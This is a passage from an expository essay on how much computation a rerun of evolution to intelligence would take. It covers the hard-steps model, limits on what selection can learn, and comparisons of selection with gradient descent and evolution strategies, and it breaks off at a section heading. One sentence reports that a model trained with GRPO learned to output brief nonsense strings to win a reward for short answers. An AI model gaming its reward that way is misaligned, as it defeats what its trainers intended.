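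Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as the non-human great apes in some respects. Complex learning and tool use evolved several times from the same primitive nervous system, which is evidence against an extremely unlikely step between early nervous systems and brains capable of these behaviors.

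All these animals, however, inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth and might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. The ancestor's nerve cells may also have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible, and that feature could have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. Similarly, eyes developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had.

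Earth's history also contains no second case of human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot extend much further, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. Shulman therefore considers it possible that a very unlikely step separates animals such as crows from humans. But the lack of a second case is weak evidence for such a step. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and no other hominids survive, so an intelligent species might usually be the only one on its planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

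In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) apply the test of repetition to the whole history of life. To judge how likely each innovation was, they count how often its function evolved, whatever the anatomy. Image-forming vision, for example, evolved at least ten times. They conclude that most of the innovations leading to complex life occur readily once life exists, but they cannot tell whether the origin of life itself was likely.

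### The hard-steps model

The dates of evolutionary events provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the planet stays habitable. The two periods depend on unrelated processes in biology and in the Sun, so we wouldn't expect them to be close. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter inferred that it typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where it does evolve, it must do so before the planet becomes uninhabitable, which he thought explained the close match on Earth.

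In Carter's model, intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if it would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson, an economist who developed the model, compared the steps to five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five in time. In one successful attempt, the locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, listed from shortest to longest. The three hardest locks took almost equally long, although they differ a hundredfold in difficulty. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how unlikely a hard step was from the time it took on Earth.

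The dates in Earth's history limit the number of hard steps. If each step has a small constant chance λ per unit of time, the chance of completing n of them in order within time t is about (λt)^n/n!. Among planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T, the fraction that finished by time t is then (t/T)^n. On average, the steps divide the period into n + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left over. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, or one fifth, which fits four steps best. With seven steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) raised an earlier estimate of one or two steps because newer climate models had shortened the time Earth has left. Hanson wrote in a letter to the magazine *Inference* that two to ten steps fit Earth's history.

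Such a small number of hard steps cannot account for all of evolution's progress, so ordinary selection must have produced the rest between them. Shulman and Bostrom also think it very likely that our lineage has passed no more than one hard step since it split from that of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. But one hard step could be enough to hide most of the difficulty of finding intelligence. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a brain with two parts, one that ordinary selection can improve and another that contains most of the complexity. The complex part appears by sheer luck and replaces a cruder mechanism that did the same job badly.

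The model also leaves out some kinds of luck. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, that the first kind to appear always fills the available niches, and that hardly any kind can develop into a human brain. Most planets would reach a permanent dead end, but intelligence would evolve on the lucky ones without unusual delay. Catastrophes also complicate the count of steps, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model so that catastrophes can undo completed steps.

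### How unlikely the steps were

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) fixes the number of steps at four and estimates their difficulty. The steps are the origins of life, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. The paper assumes that each step had a constant chance of happening per unit of time. Its prior for each step's expected waiting time is log-uniform from a few minutes to 10^19 years, so every order of magnitude in that range is equally probable. It then updates on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers can only exist where every transition happened in time.

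The table gives the probability that the chance of completing all the transitions on a planet like Earth exceeds each threshold. The probabilities before the update are in brackets.

| Transitions included | Above 1% | Above 10^−12 | Above 10^−24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 2.6% (42%) | 25% (66%) | 68% (94%) |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 0.22% (27%) | 5.9% (51%) | 30% (84%) |
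| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 0.03% (18%) | 1.4% (39%) | 11% (71%) |

The fossil dates are strong evidence against very fast transitions, which would have happened sooner, but they fit slow and astronomically slow transitions equally well. The probability given to chances below 10^−24 therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of 10^19 years. In the model with four transitions, that limit would have to fall to about 16 billion years for even a tenth of the probability to go to chances above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable, since a transition might need a rare combination of many parts. They acknowledge that a second independent origin of any transition would rule out extreme difficulty for that transition, and that accepting SIA would reverse their conclusion.

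Newer evidence from chemical traces and fossils suggests that life began within 700 million years of the first oceans, and *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) concludes that life starts quickly on planets like ours. However, Brewer and colleagues find that this early date still does not rule out a low probability of life arising.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Transitions that seem to have happened once may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out. Or the earliest lineage may have taken the niche and kept others from repeating the transition. Evidence of a repeated transition could easily vanish. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired photosynthetic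 structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants, but only three photosynthetic species in its genus are known. If they had died out long ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a second origin of these structures.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live permanently in a place, and fire in the open air needs about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably had enough oxygen for people for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. On this explanation, humans could have evolved fairly promptly once conditions allowed. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal does not refute the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of that model with late oxygen, and it still gave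 over 60% probability to chances below 10^−12, though this again depends on their prior.

Hanson grants in his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, that each transition might have had to wait for a suitable environment. But the major transitions are spaced roughly evenly, and the typical gap is close to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain this pattern, which Hanson would otherwise consider a remarkable coincidence. How strong this objection is depends on which transitions count as major, and physicists, futurists and others have proposed lists that only partly overlap.

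Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that two transitions were truly hard: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, and in a cell the code itself specifies that machinery, so both have to become stable together. They conjecture that evolution can reach this joint stability only along a narrow path, and that small disturbances push it off that path. They don't estimate the probability of either transition, but if they are right, one of the main obstacles, symbolic language, came after animals had large brains.

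### What follows for the cost of a rerun

Under SIA, or if Mills and colleagues are right, the correction for luck is at most some orders of magnitude, and 10^41 FLOP remains a usable starting point. Under the rule of Brewer and colleagues, the correction could reach a factor of 10^24 even if the universe contained only the stars we can observe, each with one suitable planet. That would raise the total to 10^65 FLOP. SSA sets no upper limit on the correction, so its size depends on the prior and on the evidence from convergence and timing.

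These corrections assume that every failed run restarts from the beginning, but a computer can continue the same run instead. Suppose intelligence takes four hard steps, each with an expected wait of a thousand times the habitable period. The chance of completing all four within one period is about (1/1000)^4/24, or 4 × 10^−14, so fresh starts would take about 24 trillion runs. At 10^41 FLOP per period, that is 2 × 10^54 FLOP. A simulated planet can stay habitable indefinitely, so a single run can continue until it succeeds, which takes 4,000 periods on average, or 4 × 10^44 FLOP. Continuing has no advantage if only one step is hard, and it does not help a population that has reached a dead end.

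An estimate of the computation an engineer needs should count only the lucky steps that the engineer has to repeat. If the unlikely steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, a search that starts with simulated neurons avoids them. Luck in the design of the earliest nervous systems matters more, because evolution's later successes all built on that design and convergent evolution cannot reveal whether it was lucky. An engineer who copies the relevant features of real neurons could benefit from that luck, but one who evolves a nervous system from nothing might need all the computation it takes to find a workable design without luck.

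An AI system that reaches an ability by another route provides evidence without this bias. People would exist to see the result whether its training succeeded or failed, so a success supports the view that the ability is not extremely hard to find, just as the evolution of sonar on Earth supports that view about sonar. Engineers can also count their failed attempts and add the computation those used. A success is direct evidence of how difficult the problem is for a designer, but not of how often evolution would produce intelligence. However, a system that learned from human writing also benefited from any luck our ancestors had in evolving intelligence.

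## What selection and gradient descent learn from each trial

A search that gets more information from each trial needs fewer trials. Natural selection gets little information from a single organism. A brain may perform billions of operations in a lifetime, but selection depends only on how many offspring the animal leaves, and that number doesn't show which genes helped. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate correction for every parameter of a neural network. This could save an enormous amount of computation, but only on tasks where someone can compute a useful gradient.

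### The speed limit on selection

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that selection can add at most about one bit of information per generation to a species, if the population doubles each generation. Half of the doubled population then dies, which amounts to a choice between two equally likely options, and such a choice carries one bit.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents in a stable population has b offspring on average, two of them survive to replace the parents. Selection therefore keeps a fraction 2/b of the offspring, which supplies at most log₂(b/2) bits per generation. The limit is one bit with four offspring per pair and three bits with sixteen. It applies to information expressed in the species' traits, not to the raw content of its DNA. For example, a species gains one bit when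 it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or when the spread of its members' body weights halves.

The limit covers all traits together, so selection for a better immune system leaves less for the brain. Harmful mutations and the wait for useful ones slow progress further. A species can exceed the limit only briefly, if it recovers an organ whose genes it still carries, as the descendants of moles might recover working eyes. If human generations last 20 years, two million years contain 100,000 of them. At less than one bit per generation, the human brain gained less than 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) of new design information in that time. Worden concludes that this is very small compared with what the mammalian brain already had.

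By this measure, evolution used a great deal of computation for each bit. Cotra's assumptions imply about 10^10 generations of worm-like ancestors and a total of about 10^41 FLOP. At one bit per generation, a single line of descent gained at most 10^10 bits, or about a gigabyte, and each bit took at least about 10^31 FLOP.

### MacKay's faster model

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay derived a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his model a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If only mutation creates variety, the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. With recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

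Worden takes the human genome to hold about 10^8 bits of information. If the bits start at random, an average individual has 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors have about 4,000 more good bits on average than the previous generation. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can gain a similar amount. The gain shrinks as bad bits become rare, but the population would still replace all 50 million bad bits with good ones within a few tens of thousands of generations, provided it is large enough that good bits don't die out by chance. At one bit per generation, the same improvement would take 50 million generations.

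Worden objects that contributions to fitness do not add up in this way. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, and a good amino acid in one place cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, so the enzymes' contributions multiply rather than add. An eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. Good variants are also much rarer than bad ones, and a population may wait many generations for one to appear. Worden adds that MacKay's measure of information requires an observer who already knows which bits are good.

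The objection is stronger for new organs than for improvements to existing ones. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly linear near the current genome, and he got the same result when he let pairs of genes interact. A product of many factors close to one also behaves much like a sum, because its logarithm is a sum. MacKay's model might therefore roughly fit small variations in a working brain, but it would not fit the origin of a new sense organ.

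Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general bound that holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination. They measure information by how far selection has moved the population's genotype frequencies from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. This information cannot grow faster than the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, which depends on how much fitness varies between individuals. In MacKay's model, the bound would allow a population of 10^4 to gain on the order of 10^4 bits per generation, which is √G in the example above. The bound therefore permits MacKay's rate but does not show that real populations come near it.

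### What a population can learn from scores

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities selection can produce at all within a reasonable number of generations. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, sets out his model. An organism is a rule r that responds to each situation x with +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best response. The performance of the rule is the average of f(x)r(x) over random situations. It equals 1 for a rule that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time. Each generation then has these steps:

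1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule.
2. Each variant responds to a limited number of random situations, and its average score there serves as an estimate of its performance.
3. If any variants beat the current rule by a set margin, one of them replaces it, with commoner variants more likely to do so.
4. If none do, a variant with about the same score replaces it. If there is no such variant either, the lineage ends.

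A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some mutation procedure reaches a performance of at least 1 − ε for every function in the class, from any starting rule, with probability at least 1 − ε. The numbers of generations, variants and situations may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than a fixed power of the input size and of 1/ε.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner submits a function h and receives the average of f(x)h(x) to within some tolerance, where f(x) is the right response to situation x. It never sees the right response to an individual situation. Every evolvable class can be learned from such queries, because scoring a variant is a query. Feldman proved the converse by showing how to build, for any such learner, an evolutionary algorithm whose mutations carry out its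 queries. In principle, selection can therefore learn whatever any algorithm could learn from the same scores. But the proof relies on a mutation procedure designed for the task, and there is no guarantee that DNA mutates this way.

The scoring rule also affects what evolution can learn. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) reports that some scoring rules let evolution match learners that use general statistical queries, which can return the average of any function of the situation and the right response. Recombination can save time in this model too. Varun Kanade showed in 2011 that if a learner with many processors needs T rounds of simultaneous queries, evolution with recombination needs on the order of T log²(n/ε) generations, where n is the size of the input.

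### Parity, where scores are useless

Parity functions cannot be learned from this kind of feedback. The input is a string of n bits, and the output depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that has 99 of 100 positions right therefore does no better than chance, just like a guess that has them all wrong, so the score can't guide gradual improvement toward the answer.

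Reyzin gives a lower bound of (Dτ² − 1)/2 statistical queries at tolerance τ for learning a class that contains D functions with almost no correlation between them. For parity on 100 bits, D is 2^100, or about 10^30. If answers are accurate to one part in a thousand (τ = 0.001), the learner needs at least about 6 × 10^23 queries.

A program that sees individual examples can solve the same problem on any computer. Each input and its correct output give one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The equation has one unknown for each position, which is 1 if the position belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it in about a million steps.

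Parity also defeats a noisy version of gradient descent and most other machine learning methods because, as Reyzin notes, they too work through statistical queries. Gaussian elimination can learn parity from individual examples, but it fails if a fixed share of the outputs are wrong, and most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for that case. Evolvability theory therefore gives no reason to expect gradient descent to learn kinds of tasks that evolution cannot. The theory also does not account for savings that are only polynomial, though a factor of a billion would be decisive for the evolution estimate.

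### A population and a Bayesian learner

Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, measured the difference in speed on a very simple task. They used the Moran model, in which a population of fixed size has one birth and one death at each step. Two types, A and B, compete, and one is twice as fit as the other. The fitter type is more likely to reproduce, but deaths are random. The researchers treated the share of type A as the population's confidence that A is fitter.

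Their alternative is a Bayesian learner, which starts with even odds and updates them by the rules of probability. Before each step, it calculates which mixture of A and B would make the next birth and death most informative, sets up that mixture and observes the result. In 12,000 runs with 1,000 individuals, the learner's average confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, while the population's levelled off after about 10,000.

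Unlike evolution, the learner knew in advance that only two fitness landscapes were possible and could choose which population to test. When Miller-Dickson and colleagues had a Bayesian learner watch the population evolve naturally instead, it identified the fitter type about as quickly as that type became the majority. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from choosing informative experiments. The population also has to replace its own members, which the learner does not. Replacing as many individuals as the population contains takes about a thousand steps, so 10,000 steps are only about ten generations. The learner's confidence also fluctuated much more from run to run.

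### Estimating a gradient from random trials

Evolution strategies apply selection to a list of d numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network. The program adds random noise to the current list μ to make N variants and scores each one. It then moves μ towards the variants that scored well. The standard estimate of the best direction is

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ f(μ + σvᵢ) vᵢ

where f is the score, σ sets the size of the noise, and each vᵢ is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A variant with a high score pulls μ strongly in its own direction. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain that on average ĝ equals the gradient of a smoothed landscape, in which every point has the average score of the variants around it.

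With a finite number of trials, the estimate is very noisy. Suppose the score is linear near μ with gradient g, and the program subtracts the score at μ from every result. Each trial then contributes (g·v)v. The part along g averages to g, but the d − 1 components of v at right angles to g don't affect the score, and each adds noise about as large as g. After N trials, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is at least as large as the gradient until N is about d. With a billion parameters and a thousand trials, the noise is a thousand times longer than the gradient. Using fewer trials per step doesn't help, because a noisier estimate requires smaller steps, and so more of them.

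Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in neural networks, avoids this noise. It runs the network once, stores the intermediate results and works backwards from the error by the chain rule. Each layer receives the slopes for the layer after it and uses them to compute its own. In a typical network, the backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass, so computing all d slopes takes about three times as much computation as one evaluation, however large d is.

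MacKay's model illustrates the possible saving. A population needs at least about √G individuals to keep good bits from dying out by chance, and it needs a few times √G generations, so it evaluates at least a few times G genomes, or several hundred million for G = 10^8. If an engineer could treat the bits as continuous numbers and differentiate the fitness function, a single backward pass would show that every bit should increase. But fitness in this model is just the sum of the bits, which is the easiest possible case for a gradient.

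*Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) derives a limit on how fast a model's parameters can gain information through stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. In a simple linear model, this limit is proportional to the batch size and inversely proportional to the noise in the data. The paper measures Fisher information, which describes how precisely someone could infer the properties of the data from the trained parameters, so the limit does not convert directly into bits per generation.

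### When few directions matter

The disadvantage of random trials can be much smaller than the number of parameters implies. Suppose a network has a billion parameters but its score depends on only 100 combinations of them. Noise in the other directions changes the parameters but not the score, so only noise within the 100 relevant directions matters. With N trials, the squared size of that noise is about 101/N times that of the gradient, so a few hundred trials give a useful estimate. The effective dimension of the task is the number of directions in which the score changes appreciably, and it can be far smaller than d.

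Backpropagation still computes the exact gradient with about as much computation as three evaluations, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of hundreds of millions to tens. In real networks, the score usually changes steeply in a few directions and slightly in many others, with no sharp boundary between relevant and irrelevant directions. The effective dimension can also change during training.

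### Experiments with evolution strategies

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to scale evolution strategies up to deep neural networks. They trained networks to play video games and control simulated bodies, and compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Evolution strategies performed similarly but needed more trial data. Later accounts disagree about how many variants Salimans and colleagues tried for each update. Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, and Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, give 10,000.

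Also in 2017, Zhang, Clune and Stanley compared evolution strategies with ordinary gradient descent at recognizing handwritten digits, a task where backpropagation can compute the gradient. Their network had about three million parameters. With a large enough population, evolution strategies performed nearly as well as gradient descent. Both studies used networks at least a thousand times smaller than today's language models, and many researchers assumed that larger networks would need an impractical number of trials.

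Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the task, called Countdown, a model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers used only 30 variants for each update and compared the results with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. They scored the same total number of training answers for each method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by some of the models. For GRPO, it shows the better of two settings.

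| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many scored answers as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. They used the same settings for all models, while Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run. In another test, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to output brief strings of nonsense symbols unless it was penalised for diverging from the original model. Evolution strategies did not do this, and their results varied much less between runs.

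The reward in Countdown depends on whether the finished answer is right, and it cannot be differentiated through the choice of words. PPO and GRPO use backpropagation, but they have to estimate the gradient of the reward from randomly sampled answers, so their estimates are noisy too. The results therefore do not show that random trials beat an exact gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies have less noise here because they make one random change to the parameters for each whole answer, whereas reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word. They say this hypothesis still needs direct evidence.

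The success of such a small population also needs explaining. With 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, the squared noise in the estimate should be more than 10^8 times the squared signal, so training could hardly succeed unless most of that noise were harmless. Qiu and colleagues suggest that low effective dimension may explain this, though they did not measure it. The models had already learned language and some arithmetic from gradient descent on huge amounts of text, so the new training may only have had to adjust existing abilities.

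### Larger populations

Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that makes very large populations practical for evolution strategies. Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every parameter of every variant. EGGROLL instead builds the random change to each parameter matrix from two much smaller matrices. In the simplest version, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This structure also lets the variants share most of their calculations. For billion-parameter models with large populations, EGGROLL trained about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

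Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model performs all its calculations on 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradient descent difficult. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. But the second model had a different design and used floating-point numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. It is also little evidence of efficiency, since a population of a million requires about a million runs of the model for every update. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needed large populations, in contrast to the 30 variants that were enough for Countdown. On Countdown, EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO.

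*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that the shortcut of using smaller random matrices increases the variance of the estimate by only 0.098% in a simplified model with matrices 4,096 entries wide. Kaya and Hashemi also reduced the number of evaluations for each random direction from two to one. With the same running time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. Even so, random trials still need more evaluations when more directions matter.

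Backpropagation matters less in small systems. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov, 2025) simulated networks of molecules that bind in pairs, with adjustable bond strengths. After 400 generations of mutation and selection, a network could distinguish three classes of chemical mixture by the concentrations of six input molecules, despite 20% noise. Across the paper's tests, the performance of evolved networks correlated closely with that of networks trained by gradient descent. The result is only a simulation so far, but it matters for laboratory work because selection needs only a measurement of each network's performance, whereas gradient descent needs a mathematical model of the bonds.

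### Selection as a form of gradient ascent

Some researchers reply that the contrast between selection and gradient descent is misleading, because selection itself follows a gradient. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, develops this view from the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. If mutations have no average direction, the change in the mean genotype from one generation to the next equals the covariance between genotype and relative fitness. This can be written as

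change in mean genotype = V × f

where V describes how much the population varies in each direction and f is the slope of the line that best fits relative fitness against genotype. In a population with little variation, f is close to the ordinary gradient of the logarithm of fitness. V acts as the step size, so a population moves only in directions in which its members differ. Grimmer shows that adding noise of a particular kind turns stochastic gradient descent and several related methods into faithful simulations of evolution. The proof assumes asexual reproduction, genotypes that vary continuously, and fitness that does not depend on what the rest of the population is like.

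In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the blogger Jacob Buckman compares training a neural network to evolution rather than to learning by an individual. But he adds that backpropagation is a far more efficient way to calculate the update that selection makes.

Selection and gradient descent therefore still differ in computation, even though they share a direction. Selection can find the slope only by letting many different organisms live and reproduce, and in a finite population the result includes random drift. Evolution strategies have the same problem because they estimate something close to the gradient by trial and error. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d and the score is smooth near the current parameters. A random list v has a length of about √d, so a larger σ would carry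 the variants out of the region where the landscape is nearly straight. The similarity suggests that when backpropagation trains a network to do something, selection could in principle have followed a similar path with far more trials, if the variation it needed was available.

### Missing and misleading gradients

Backpropagation needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 at an edge, its slope is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent gets no information. Evolution strategies can still make progress by testing random variants. If the edge is one standard deviation (σ) from the current position, about 16% of the variants land beyond it and score 1, and their average lies in the direction of the edge. Integer parameters and rewards for finished answers create the same kind of problem, which random trials can handle in the same way.

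A gradient can also exist but be useless. In a network that feeds its output back into itself, each step may enlarge the effect of a small change. If every step multiplies the effect by 1.5, a hundred steps multiply it by more than 10^17, and the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to the current parameters. If every step shrinks the effect, the gradient is close to zero. An evolution strategy compares the scores of variants whose parameters differ noticeably, so it can average over small-scale irregularities in the score.

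This advantage is limited in large networks. To keep the total length of a random change at 1 in a network with a million parameters, σ has to be about 0.001. The variants then move only about 0.001 in any one direction, so they will miss an edge much further away. Neither method can detect a higher peak across a broad valley, although a population spread over the landscape may already have members on the other side.

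How much computation an engineer can save depends heavily on the task. In a rerun of evolution that scores simulated animals by survival, births and deaths are abrupt events, and the score arrives only after a long chain of actions. The engineer would probably have to use random trials or reinforcement learning, and would lose much of the advantage of backpropagation. Backpropagation works at full efficiency on a task such as predicting the next word of a text, because the error is smooth and a program can calculate it at every word. But the engineer then has to find a smooth task that leads to the same abilities as selection for survival did.

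## Why reusing old solutions shortens the search

Selection, random trials and gradient descent all lack a slope to follow on a flat stretch of a fitness landscape. Many new functions may have to start on a flat stretch, because selection cannot favour a sequence that does not yet perform the function at all. Starting a new search from parts or solutions that an earlier search found can shorten the search even there. The reduction can be exponential, but only if something useful is already close to the target.

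### Drifting across flat ground

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) examines how the time needed to discover a new biological function grows with L, the length of the genetic sequence that encodes it. Bacterial genes average about 1,000 letters and human genes about 3,000. At these lengths, it matters greatly whether the time grows polynomially with L or exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor with each added letter.

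In their model, a population reproduces asexually and each mutation changes one letter of a sequence. Mutations are so rare that each one takes over the population or dies out before the next appears, so the population can be treated as a single point moving through the space of sequences. The target consists of all sequences that differ from a central sequence in at most a share c of positions, and every sequence in it performs the function. The target can be huge, with about 10^18 sequences when L = 100 and c = 0.1. Outside the target, all sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random.

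Real landscapes are more rugged than this. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that raising every valley and minor peak to the same level makes the search easier, because the population cannot get stuck on a minor peak as it might in nature. A search that is hopeless on the simplified landscape should therefore be hopeless on the original too.

If a sequence differs from the centre in i of its L positions, it has 3L possible mutations, because each position can mutate to three other letters. Of these, i correct a wrong letter, 2i swap one wrong letter for another, and 3(L − i) change a correct letter to a wrong one. The odds of moving away from the centre rather than closer are 3(L − i) to i. They are even when three quarters of the letters are wrong, which is also the typical distance of a random sequence from the centre, since a random letter is right one time in four. Closer to the centre,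 drift pushes the population back out. When half the letters are wrong, for example, mutations that increase the distance are three times as likely as those that reduce it.

The threshold for c is therefore three quarters. If c is at least 3/4, drift reaches the target in a time that grows no faster than L². If c is smaller, the expected time grows exponentially. The accompanying *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”* give a lower bound for long enough sequences of

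(6/(4c + 3))^((3 − 4c)L/16)

steps. This bound is very loose. For c = 1/2 and L = 1,000 it comes to only about 90,000 steps, while the numerical estimate is about 10^65. The table gives the estimated number of steps for several cases. Chatterjee and colleagues extrapolated the longest times from calculations on shorter sequences.

| Share of positions that may be wrong (c) | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
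|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

Bacteria have lived on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years. If they divide every 20 to 30 minutes, that allows at most about 10^14 generations. A lineage that drifted one step per generation would have no realistic chance of finding a function encoded in 1,000 letters, even if half the letters could be wrong. Only about one sequence in 10^64 would meet that target, and drift does no better than picking sequences at random.

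Adding a fitness slope near the target hardly shortens the search. In one calculation, each correct letter raises fitness by 1%, but only once fewer than half the letters are wrong. For populations of 1,000 or more, the expected time is still 1.3 × 10^65 steps, because the population spends almost all of that time reaching the point where fitness starts to rise.

### Parallel searches, more targets and recombination

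Searching with many populations at once is still very unlikely to succeed if they all start far from the target. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of 10^24 separate populations that each search for 10^14 generations. Together they take 10^38 steps, but a single success is expected to take 10^65, and the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 10^−26. If one search takes exponential time and the number of searches grows only polynomially with L, the chance that any of them succeeds in polynomial time is negligible.

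More targets help only if there are astronomically many. If m target centres lie at random in the space, the expected time is at least e^(2(3/4 − c)²L)/m. For L = 1,000 and c = 1/2, this is about 2 × 10^54 divided by m, so the search would still be expected to take more than 10^24 steps with 10^30 separate targets. Some functions may be common enough to find this way. In 1993, Bartel and Szostak isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme, from a large pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that this may work for short sequences, but not as a general solution for long ones.

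Recombination speeds up a search by a factor that grows at most in proportion to L or, in the most favourable model cited, to L times the population size. With L around 1,000 and a billion individuals, the larger factor would be about 10^12, which would cut a search of 10^65 steps to 10^53. MacKay found a large benefit from recombination because his fitness landscape slopes upward everywhere. On such a landscape, even a population without recombination finishes in polynomial time.

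### Starting close to the target

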